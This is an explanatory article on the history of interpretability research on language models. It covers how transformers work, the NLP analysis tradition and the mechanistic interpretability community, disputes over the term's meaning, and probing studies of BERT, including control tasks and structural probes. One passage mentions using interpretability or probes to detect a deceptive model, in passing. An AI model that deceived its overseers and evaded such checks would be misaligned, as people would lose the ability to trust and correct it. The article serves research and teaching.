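# Mechanistic interpretability and the academic tradition of analysing language models

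## What are the two research traditions?

A language model is a neural network that predicts words from the words around them. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights to improve its predictions. Nobody writes the resulting program's rules by hand, and no one can say how it works. Interpretability research tries to find out. Two groups of researchers began studying language models in this way separately. The first formed from about 2016 within natural language processing (NLP), the academic field that gets computers to handle human language. The second started with networks that classify images and turned to language models in 2021. Many of its members joined because they worried about the risks of advanced AI. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, observe that early researchers on language networks and vision networks studied related questions,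 sometimes with similar techniques, but often treated the two as separate lines of work.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the models in this history are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. An example sentence from *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), "This is preposterous!", is enough to show how a transformer works.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 30,000 to 250,000 entries. Common words are single tokens and rarer words are split into several, so the sentence might become six tokens: *this*, *is*, *prepo*, *ster*, *ous* and *!*. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) whose values it learned in training. The embedding of *ster* is the same in every sentence, so it doesn't yet contain any information about the context. The basic design also doesn't account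 for word order, so most models add information about each token's position.

The six vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually between 10 and 100. Each layer has a set of attention heads and a feed-forward network. Both add their output to the incoming vectors instead of replacing them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

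Attention heads move information from one token position to another. Suppose the model has got as far as *ous* and has to predict what comes next. A head compares the vector at *ous* with the vector at each position up to and including it, and gives each a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. If the scores were 2 for *prepo*, 1 for *ster* and 0 for the remaining three (made-up numbers), the weights would come out at about 0.56, 0.21 and 0.08 each. The head then takes a weighted average of what the five positions hold, transforms it, and adds the result to the vector at *ous*. In symbols, with $x_j$ for the vector at position $j$ and $a_{ij}$ for the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the head adds

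$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

where the four $W$ matrices are weights fixed by training and $d_h$ is the size of the head's internal vectors. Two of the matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, settle where the information comes from. The other two settle what the head copies. Elhage and colleagues made much of this separation, because it lets a researcher study the two questions one at a time.

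The feed-forward network works on each position alone. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size:

$$x_i \;\rightarrow\; x_i + g(x_i W_{\mathrm{in}})\,W_{\mathrm{out}}$$

The numbers that come out of the function $g$ are the feed-forward neurons. A neuron with a high value adds its own row of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ to the vector, and a neuron at zero adds nothing. (Both formulas leave out a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in a workable range.)

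After the last layer, the model converts the vector at *ous* into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. If the model predicts well, *!* ranks high. Because every component added its output to that vector, the score for *!* is a sum, with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward network and one for the original embedding. Much of the research described in later sections depends on splitting predictions up in this way.

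An activation is any number or vector that the network computes while processing an input. Activations change with the input, whereas the weights are fixed after training. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "representation" as a synonym for "activation", and the term is common in the NLP literature.

### Encoders and decoder-only models

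In the example, the token *ous* could use information only from itself and the tokens to its left. This restriction defines decoder-only models such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Such a model predicts the next token at every position, and it can generate text by appending its prediction to the input and running again.

In an encoder model, the vector at each position can also take in information from later tokens. The best-known encoder is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google. BERT's vector at *is* can take in information from *prepo*, *ster* and *ous*, while GPT-2's cannot, so the vectors at the same position in the same sentence may hold quite different information in the two models.

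Training BERT to predict the next word wouldn't work, because each position has access to every other, including the one that holds the answer. Devlin and colleagues instead trained it to fill in blanks. They picked 15% of the tokens at random and had the model recover them from the rest. With *prepo* hidden, for example, BERT has to predict it from *this*, *is*, *ster*, *ous* and *!*. The researchers replaced most of the chosen tokens with a special marker. Since the marker would never appear when people later used the model, they replaced a tenth of the chosen tokens with random ones and left another tenth unchanged. People mostly used BERT by training it a little further on a particular task, such as classifying sentences or finding the answer to a question in a passage.

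Otherwise the two designs are similar. Devlin and colleagues made the smaller version of BERT the same size as OpenAI's first GPT so that they could compare the two. The smaller BERT has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers, 12 attention heads per layer and about 110 million weights. A researcher can look at every one of its 144 heads, but looking at every feed-forward neuron is much harder because each layer has 3,072 of them. Analysts worked mainly on BERT at first and moved to decoder-only models as those grew larger and more capable.

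### The NLP analysis tradition

Before neural networks became common, many NLP systems used features that people had designed, such as word classes, syntactic categories and relations of meaning. Researchers could, in theory, check how much each feature mattered to a system's output. They couldn't do this with networks that map text directly to an output. According to *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018), much of the analysis work tried to learn how these networks capture the linguistic concepts that the older systems had made explicit. For example, researchers could ask whether a network represents a noun as plural without being given rules of grammar, or whether it groups words into phrases and, if so, in which layer.

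Such questions are older than the current models. Belinkov and Glass trace them to 1986, when David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to form English past tenses and also analysed a version with eight inputs and eight outputs, small enough to describe completely. Around 1990, Jeffrey Elman trained networks on artificial sentences and examined whether their internal states grouped words by grammatical category.

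*Mechanistic?*, a short history of both communities by Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), dates the start of the modern work to 2016. Most networks at that time were recurrent. They read a text one word at a time and carried a running internal state forward. That year, Tal Linzen and colleagues tested them on subject-verb agreement, a good example of what the tradition cared about. In "the girl who had three dogs plays", the verb has to agree with *girl*, although *dogs* is nearer. A network that went by the nearest noun would get this wrong, so the test distinguishes sensitivity to sentence structure from sensitivity to neighbouring words. According to Belinkov and Glass, the recurrent networks handled many common cases but needed direct training on agreement for the harder ones.

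Tests of this kind owe a lot to the study of human language. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019), a report on the first BlackboxNLP workshop, lists psychology, linguistics and neuroscience alongside machine learning as sources of inspiration. The workshop took place in the same autumn that BERT appeared. BERT set records on eleven language tasks, and Google made the trained model available for download. So many people began to study how it worked that the activity became known as BERTology.

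### From image circuits to language models

The other line of research starts in March 2020 with *Zoom In*, an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), all then at OpenAI. They proposed that single neurons, and even single weights, were worth serious investigation. They thought most interpretability research looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour, whereas they preferred to start with the parts. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons. The project's overview page at Distill, an online journal, presents this as a number that a group effort could still manage.

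Two terms from the essay recur throughout this history. A feature is something in the image that a neuron or combination of neurons responds to, such as a curve at a certain angle. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues described how the network builds a car detector from detectors for wheels and windows. They called their general claims speculative and took their models of good evidence from neuroscience and cell biology. They did not draw on linguistics, and had no reason to, because the network classified images.

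Several of these researchers then moved to Anthropic, an AI company, and on 22 December 2021 Elhage and colleagues published the first results of applying the same approach to transformers. They said they had changed subject for safety reasons. Large language models kept showing unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviour, even years after training, and the researchers hoped that taking the computation apart would help to explain such problems or even anticipate them. They called the project mechanistic interpretability, a term that has since acquired several meanings. The models they studied had at most two layers and no feed-forward networks, at a time when GPT-3 had 96 layers, and they wrote that they had made much less progress on the feed-forward part.

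Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how the work attracted people from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning altogether. These newcomers had often come to believe that language models threatened human existence and that understanding the models better could reduce the threat. Since 2021, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme, has been one of their main routes into the field. These newcomers wrote mainly for blogs and online forums.

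The older tradition did not share this motive. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) write in *Unboxing the Black Box* that AI safety was the common goal of both communities, citing Saphra and Wiegreffe. But Saphra and Wiegreffe associate the worry about catastrophic risk with the newcomers, and attribute social responsibility, curiosity and a wish for better tools to both communities. Belinkov and Glass list safety, along with accountability, trust and fairness, among the usual arguments for interpretability in machine learning generally, but they base their case for analysing language networks in particular on the linguistic concepts.

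### Timeline

Most of the dates up to 2024 follow the slides of a talk that Saphra and Wiegreffe gave on their paper.

- **2016:** NLP researchers publish the first focused analyses of linguistic structure in modern neural networks.
- **October 2018:** Google researchers publish BERT.
- **Autumn 2018:** The first BlackboxNLP workshop meets.
- **March 2020:** Olah and colleagues open the Circuits series on image models.
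- **July 2020:** The annual ACL conference, the main one in NLP, adds a track for interpretability and analysis.
- **December 2021:** Anthropic starts a successor series on transformers.
- **March 2022:** Anthropic researchers publish their report on induction heads, a type of attention head.
- **2023:** Work that calls itself mechanistic interpretability begins to appear at academic conferences.
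- **2024:** The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hosts its first workshop on mechanistic interpretability.
- **November 2025:** Kowalska and Kwaśnicka survey the field and recount the clash between the communities.
- **2026:** Barez and colleagues publish a survey whose authors come from both.

### Who belongs to which community

By 2022 both groups were studying transformers that process text, so a paper's subject no longer showed which group it came from, and its method was not a reliable sign either. Saphra and Wiegreffe therefore classify papers by their lead authors. They count a paper as part of the mechanistic interpretability community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or through the associated AI alignment community, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They count it as part of the NLP community if its lead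 authors have close ties to the interpretability researchers around the ACL. The classification does not depend on what authors call their own work, and two papers that use the same technique on the same model can be classified differently.

This rule is workable for writing history, but applying it takes personal knowledge of who trained with whom, which a reader cannot get from the papers. The two people who made this distinction had also both published on the NLP side of it.

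The rule also works less well for more recent years. Mor Geva, whose research on feed-forward layers appeared at NLP conferences, helped to organise the 2024 ICML workshop with Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the 2021 Anthropic paper. Geva is also a senior adviser on the survey by Barez and colleagues, which Saphra and Belinda Li co-wrote. Li lists both MIT and Anthropic as affiliations. Many people now belong to both communities, and for them the rule shows only which one they joined first.

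## Where did the term "mechanistic interpretability" come from, and what does it mean?

NLP researchers sometimes wrote about "mechanisms" before the word was part of a field's name. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to Yonatan Belinkov's 2018 doctoral thesis on translation and speech recognition networks, which used "mechanisms" to mean how a network carries out an algorithm internally. They connect this use to David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, who proposed in 1976 that scientists could describe the same system at several levels, such as the task it performs, the procedure it follows and the hardware that runs it.

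The word "mechanistic" came from computer vision. The goal of the first Circuits essay, published in March 2020, was to understand the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights", a phrase that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote. Chris Olah, the essay's lead author, coined the full term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's output. In the simplest version, if $S_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$ on image $x$, the brightness of the map at pixel $p$ is

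$$M_p = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

which measures how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. If the network labels a photograph "dog", one would hope to see the dog light up and the lawn stay dark.

Maps like these were the main interpretability method in computer vision at the time, but doubts about them were growing. In 2018, for example, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that some methods still produced much the same map, so those maps could hardly have shown what the network had learned.

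Olah described the effect of these doubts in two social media posts from 2024, which Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint. Many colleagues at Google Brain deeply distrusted saliency maps, and one senior colleague had concluded that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would get such people to take a second look. After moving to OpenAI, Olah used the term for the specific goal of understanding how a network's weights correspond to algorithms.

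*Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kästner and Crook, illustrates the difference with CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the label shows that it mattered, but doesn't explain why CLIP went by the writing instead of the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

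### The comparison with a compiled program

Olah was already describing the goal as reverse engineering in 2020, in the slides of a talk called *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. Olah asked whether anyone could reverse engineer a neural network, and noted that interpretability research generally didn't try to. One slide shows a network as code full of unknowns, with lines such as "is_dog = ???". To fill them in, a researcher would have to understand all the neurons and then the weights that connect them.

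The Circuits researchers tried this on a small scale. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), they worked out from the weights of InceptionV1 how it detects curves, then built a network by hand that used the same ideas. Its neurons responded to test curves of various sizes and orientations in roughly the same way as the originals. This is good evidence that they had understood the algorithm, at least for one family of neurons.

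Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability in December 2021. They described it as an attempt to reverse engineer the detailed computations of transformers, much as a programmer might try to turn a complicated binary back into readable source code. A binary is the version of a program that a computer runs, without the names and comments that help people understand the code.

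In June 2022, Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* extended the comparison. It matches a network's weights to a program's binary, the architecture to the processor that runs the binary, and the activations to the computer's memory. A neuron, or a particular combination of neurons, corresponds to a variable.

Olah used the comparison to argue for studying weights. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their size. Even an image of 100 pixels, each black or white, has about $10^{30}$ versions, so nobody can understand a network by going through its inputs one at a time. Saliency maps avoid this problem by covering only the neighbourhood of a single input. A network's weights, like a program's code, are a finite description of what it does on every input.

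Olah warned people who wanted "a short explanation" that mechanistic interpretability would be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. It also depends on dividing the activations into parts that can be understood separately. An instruction such as y = x + 5 means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so they make poor variables. Olah thought that finding understandable parts was arguably the central task.

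### Four meanings

By 2024 researchers were using the term for much more than this, and Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguished four meanings. The narrow technical meaning is research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model. A causal mechanism is a function that turns some variables (the causes) into others (the effects), and it has to explain at least part of how the model gets from input to output. To establish one, researchers need causal evidence, for instance from changing an activation and checking whether the output changes. A correlation between an activation and some property of the input isn't enough.

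The broad technical meaning covers any research that describes a model's internals. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the shift to this meaning may have been inevitable. Nobody can reverse engineer a network without looking inside it, and the usual definitions didn't specify which methods were acceptable.

The other two meanings are cultural. The narrow one covers any work produced by the mechanistic interpretability community. In a popular 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda avoided a strict technical definition and wrote that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. The broad one covers all interpretability research on AI, especially on language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that NLP researchers had practical reasons to accept the broad meaning, because students and funders were looking for work called mechanistic interpretability. When Sasha Rush, a professor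 at Cornell Tech, asked people who had not yet started a PhD which area most excited them, they overwhelmingly answered mechanistic interpretability.

Four cases show how far apart the meanings are:

- a linear probe that predicts a word's part of speech from a model's activations
- the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it
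- ROME, a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues on locating facts in GPT models and editing them
- a behavioural test, such as the one on subject-verb agreement, that looks only at a model's outputs

| Case | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | No | Yes | Depends on the authors | Yes |
| Induction head | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
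| ROME | Yes | Yes | No, according to Nanda's guide | Yes |
| Behavioural test | No | No | Depends on the authors | Yes |

Only the induction head counts under all four meanings. A probe could satisfy the narrow technical meaning if the researcher also intervened on what the probe found, as some NLP researchers did from 2018. Whether it counts culturally depends on who trained it. Belinkov and colleagues' 2017 work using probes on translation models belongs to the NLP tradition. Saphra and Wiegreffe classify a 2024 paper by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, which used linear probes on true and false statements, as mechanistic interpretability.

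ROME is the oddest case. Nanda's guide classified it as non-mechanistic, even though ROME uses activation patching (swapping activations between runs of a model), which the guide classified as mechanistic and credited to ROME. Neither technical meaning of the term fits both classifications. The broad cultural meaning avoids such puzzles by including everything, but then the label doesn't help readers guess what a paper did.

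### Stricter definitions

Some researchers want to narrow the term further. Atticus Geiger, Aaron Mueller and others have argued that a mechanistic explanation should cover the complete causal path from a model's input to its output. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of a model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". The induction head explains how the model finds what followed "A" earlier. A complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises the input as a repeating two-token pattern, and how it gets from attending to the earlier tokens to predicting "B". Under this definition, induction heads would not count as a mechanistic explanation, and neither would most of the field's early work. As of 2024, few researchers had adopted it.

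Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose another strict definition. It requires explanations that are about the model itself, refer to things that exist in it, trace causes and can be proved wrong. A probe's accuracy score would not satisfy this, because it shows that information is present without showing that the model uses it.

Philosophers of science had their own idea of a mechanism long before this debate. Biologists explain an organism by finding its working parts and showing how their organised activities produce what it does. The philosophers Kästner and Crook recommend the same approach for AI. Researchers would break a behaviour down into smaller functions (decomposition), assign each function to a part of the network (localisation), and rebuild the system from what they had learned (recomposition). Kästner and Crook use the work published in Distill as their example, and the hand-built curve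 detectors are a clear case of recomposition.

They also think that complex AI systems are better studied as organisms than merely as technical artefacts. This fits awkwardly with the comparison to a compiled program. A reverse engineer knows that a program had sensible variables to recover because someone wrote its source code, but nobody wrote a network's weights, so researchers have to find out whether it has neat parts at all. The biological view also requires more understanding of the whole system. An induction head has a known function, but a biologist would still want to know how it works with the rest of the network.

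### Who has a claim to the name?

Some critics see the name as a way to escape a bad reputation. In a comment on Lee Sharkey's 2025 essay *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, one reader claimed that Olah coined the term to distance the circuits work from explanation methods with fundamental weaknesses, and that mechanistic methods then repeatedly failed in exactly the same ways.

Olah's own account supports the first part of this, since he meant the term to set the work apart from saliency maps. But reading an algorithm from the weights really is different from scoring pixels, and Saphra and Wiegreffe, who both come from the NLP side, call the approach "crucial and novel within computer vision". The boundary has weakened since then, as mechanistic interpretability researchers now also use gradient-based attribution, the family of methods that includes saliency maps.

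NLP researchers have a different objection. They had occasionally borrowed saliency methods, but mostly studied attention patterns, probes, individual neurons and the geometry of representations, sometimes with causal interventions. So when Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, the name no longer distinguished a new kind of method from an old one. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that some earlier NLP research fits both technical meanings of the term, although people don't always count it as mechanistic. In 2024 Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher at MIT, wrote that the distinction seemed to be mainly one of "the authors' social network".

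This objection is convincing for the two technical meanings in use by 2024, but weaker for Olah's original goal, because most probing and attention studies were not attempts to recover an algorithm from a model's weights.

Sharkey traces the field back further, applying the label to vision research from about 2012 onwards, including a 2013 study in which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised the internal features of an image classifier. Sharkey thinks the field inherited nearly all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older line of research on neural networks as models of the mind. For example, researchers often study a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most, which is basically how David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied neurons in the visual system in 1959. Sharkey called the boundary of mechanistic interpretability "fairly arbitrary"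 in a reply to a comment on the essay.

### How the meaning widened in 2025 and 2026

The field's own workshops show how quickly the meaning changed. For the first one, at ICML in July 2024, Barez, Chan and colleagues defined the subject in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* as reverse engineering trained networks to understand their algorithms and internal structure. The announcement already welcomed work that wasn't "traditional" mechanistic interpretability, but the workshop's website treated linear probes as a baseline for mechanistic methods to beat. It also listed representation engineering, which reads and steers a model through directions in its activations, as "non-mechanistic".

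In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, included probes for chosen concepts among the field's own methods. That August, the organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at the NeurIPS conference invited any paper that improved researchers' ability to use a network's internal states to understand it, and said they took "an expansive view" of what counted. More than 600 people attended the workshop.

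Later in 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published an essay called *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had moved from trying to reverse engineer models completely to using whatever methods helped with concrete safety problems, but they still called their field mechanistic interpretability. On AI safety forums, some people now call the original project "ambitious mech interp". The meaning of the term can therefore depend on when a text was written. A writer in 2022 who hoped that mechanistic interpretability would detect a deceptive model probably meant that researchers would understand the model's computations, while someone who writes the same sentence now may only mean that a probe would detect the deception.

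For the ICML workshop of July 2026, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno defined the field as "the study of how neural networks function" and built the programme around the debate between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches. The call for papers invited methods, tools, applications, evaluations and theory, and the posters included work on linear probes. Barez and colleagues cite another of the workshop's papers, *Building better activation oracles*. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. Researchers can use one to read those activations without working out the algorithm that produced them.

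The older meaning is still in use. When NEMI, a New England workshop, met in Boston in August 2026, its organisers described the field as reverse engineering and circuit analysis, along with "other techniques" for understanding how models compute.

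## What did probing show about the information inside BERT?

Much of the early evidence about BERT came from probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to predict some property of a text, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. If the probe predicts well on new text, the activations must contain information about that property. Probing had several names at first, and Alishahi and colleagues list "auxiliary task", "diagnostic classifier" and "decoding" among them.

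Probing showed that a simple classifier can extract a lot of grammatical information from BERT's activations. Researchers argued for several more years before they worked out how much of the classifier's accuracy came from BERT's representations and how much from the classifier's own training.

### How to train a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether BERT represents parts of speech. *Play* is a verb in "they play chess" and a noun in "the play was long", so a good answer has to depend on the context. The researcher would:

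1. Freeze the model, so that its weights can't adapt to the new task.
2. Run sentences through it and store the vector for each word at one layer, together with the correct tag. If BERT splits a word into several tokens, the researcher can average their vectors.
3. Train a classifier to predict the tag from the vector. The simplest kind is linear. For a vector $h$, it computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Ah+b)$, which gives a probability for each tag, and training adjusts only $A$ and $b$.
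4. Test the classifier on new sentences. For some properties it is also important to use new words. Otherwise a probe for tense could simply memorise that *walked* is past.

For English, researchers often use the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text with grammatical annotations. It has 45 part-of-speech tags and about 40,000 training sentences. A linear probe that predicts these tags from vectors of 1,024 numbers, the size used in the larger version of BERT, has about 46,000 weights. Many researchers preferred a small neural network with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, which has more than a million weights. Much of the later argument was about what a probe of that size could learn by itself.

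### Early probes on whole sentences

Before BERT, researchers used probes to study networks that compress a whole sentence into one vector. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) used 200,000 Wikipedia sentences to test whether probes could predict three basic properties: which of eight ranges a sentence's length fell into, whether it contained a given word, and which of two words came first. On vectors from a recurrent network trained to reproduce its input, the probes got length right 82% to 87% of the time, against 20% for always guessing the most common range. They got word order right up to 91% of the time, against 50% by chance.

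The researchers also tried averaging the vectors of the words in each sentence. This discards word order, and they expected it to discard sentence length too, but the probes still reached 65% on length and 70% on order. An average of many vectors tends to be closer to zero than an average of a few, so its size indicates how long the sentence is. The probes probably did well on order because some words usually come before others in English. A probe can therefore succeed by using a cue that nobody anticipated.

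Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, tried to remove such cues. They designed ten tasks with 100,000 training sentences each. In the tense task, for example, no target verb appeared in both the training and the test sentences. They also compared trained encoders with encoders whose weights were random. The table gives some of their accuracies, in percent, for one recurrent design, whose trained version had learned to translate English into French.

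| Task | Guessing | Averaged word vectors | Untrained encoder | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Subject singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped or not | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |

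The trained translation encoder scored 89.5% on tense, only 0.3 points more than an untrained encoder. Without that comparison, the score would have looked like an impressive result for translation training. The verbs in a sentence mostly share a tense, so even when the target verbs were new, the other verbs indicated the answer. Training helped more with phrase structure, and it made individual words harder to recover.

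### The order of linguistic levels in BERT

Older language systems often worked as a pipeline. They tagged parts of speech, parsed the sentence, found names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles), and then decided which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference). Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) reported in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that the same sequence appears in BERT's layers, from bottom to top.

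They froze BERT and trained probes for eight tasks. Each probe received only the vectors for the words it had to label, so any information about the context had to be in those vectors already. For coreference, the probe received the vectors for two expressions, such as *the followers* and *they*.

Tenney and colleagues located each task in two ways. In the first, the probe received a weighted mixture of all the layers and learned the weights during training. The average layer, counted with these weights, indicates where the useful information is. In the second, they trained a series of probes. The first received only the word embeddings, and each later one could use one more layer. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the improvement in score when layer $\ell$ becomes available, the "expected layer" for a task in a model with $L$ layers is

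$$\bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

In a made-up example, a probe scores 80 with embeddings alone, then 90, 94 and 95 as layers 1, 2 and 3 are added. The improvements are 10, 4 and 1, so the expected layer is $(1\cdot10+2\cdot4+3\cdot1)/15 = 1.4$.

Both measures put parts of speech first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order was much the same in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT. Information about syntax was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over most of the network.

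The order holds on average, but individual sentences can depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the lower layers labelled *toronto* as a place. In higher layers, after the probe for semantic roles had identified Toronto as what the verb acts on, the label changed to an organisation (the sports team).

The averages also depend on how many easy cases a task has. Probes got 89% of part-of-speech tags right from the embeddings alone. In the 24-layer model, the largest improvements for many tasks came in layers 1 to 7, whereas the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues thought that shallow statistical cues were enough for many examples and that these examples lowered the expected layer. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) also partly explains a task's expected layer by how much context the task requires.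 The ranking therefore reflects the test data as well as BERT. Tenney and colleagues called their study exploratory, and it covered only one encoder, leaving open whether decoder-only models follow the same order.

### Syntax trees as distances

Tenney and colleagues gave the probe the words to label. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether the vectors contain a sentence's whole syntax tree. Hewitt's blog post on the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the words "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who was out of food. In the syntax tree, *was* is one step from *chef* and four steps from *store*.

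If you know the number of steps between every pair of words, you can rebuild the tree by joining all the pairs that are one step apart. Hewitt and Manning therefore looked for a way of measuring distance between BERT's vectors that matches distance in the tree. BERT's vectors hold much else besides syntax, so the probe first multiplies them by a matrix $B$, which can pick out the relevant part. The predicted distance between words $i$ and $j$ is

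$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{\!\top}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

Training chooses $B$ to make these values as close as possible to the true tree distances $d_T$, averaged over the pairs of words in each sentence $s$ of length $|s|$:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(w_i,w_j)-d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\,\Big|$$

The researchers squared the distance because it worked better, and geometry may explain why. If each edge of the tree were a step of length one, at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras the squared distance between two words would equal the number of edges between them.

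To get a tree for a new sentence, they connected all the words with the set of links that had the smallest total predicted distance. For the best layer of the larger BERT, this tree contained 82.5% of the true edges. The figure was 77.0% for ELMo, a recurrent model from 2018 that also gives each word a vector that depends on its context. It was 59.8% for an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word embeddings, and 48.9% for linking each word to the next. A second probe, which predicted each word's depth in the tree, found the root of the sentence about 90% of the time in BERT. Allowing $B$ to keep more than 64 or 128 of the 1,024 dimensions brought no further improvement.

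This is stronger evidence than a high score on tagging, because the hypothesis is much narrower. A single matrix has to work for every sentence, and it can only stretch, rotate or discard directions. BERT's own training also included no syntax trees.

*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the probe with an ordinary parser of the same size, and the parser recovered edges better in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English. So the distance formula is not the best way to extract trees from these vectors. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that distance alone can't express the type or direction of a grammatical relation, such as which of two words is the subject of the other.

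### Untrained networks

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared how much grammar recurrent networks of the same design learn from different training tasks. They probed each network for parts of speech and for finer tags that describe a word's role in the sentence. Language models did best, and those trained on one million sentences did better than translation models trained on five million.

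Zhang and Bowman included an untrained network as a baseline, and it was only 3 points behind the best language model on parts of speech and 8 points behind on the finer tags. They suspected that its random weights preserved the identities of neighbouring words, and that the probe memorised which tags went with which combinations of words. To check, they trained probes to identify the neighbouring words, and these did better on the untrained network than on any of the trained ones.

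They also separated the two cases by giving the probe less to memorise. With 1% of the probe's training data, the best language model lost 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on the finer tags. The untrained network fell below every trained model and below the rule of giving each word its most frequent tag.

An untrained network has since been a natural baseline for probing results. The structural probe does well against this baseline, scoring almost 23 points higher on BERT than on the untrained network. Tenney and colleagues compared BERT only with its own word embeddings, so their study doesn't show how much of the pattern an untrained network would share.

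### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured memorisation directly. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that *ran* might always be tagged as an adjective and *the* as a number, and trained the probe to predict these tags instead of the real ones. Because the tags are random, the probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

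They tested probes for parts of speech on the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes perform almost equally well on the real task, but the larger one can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 neurons barely reduced its accuracy and removed much of its capacity to memorise. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, didn't reliably help. On a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on, the larger type of probe did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

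Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). An untrained network reached 96.3% accuracy, so on accuracy alone the second layer appears to add almost nothing, but the untrained network's selectivity was only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the first layer get more help from the identity of the word, which is easier to recover there.

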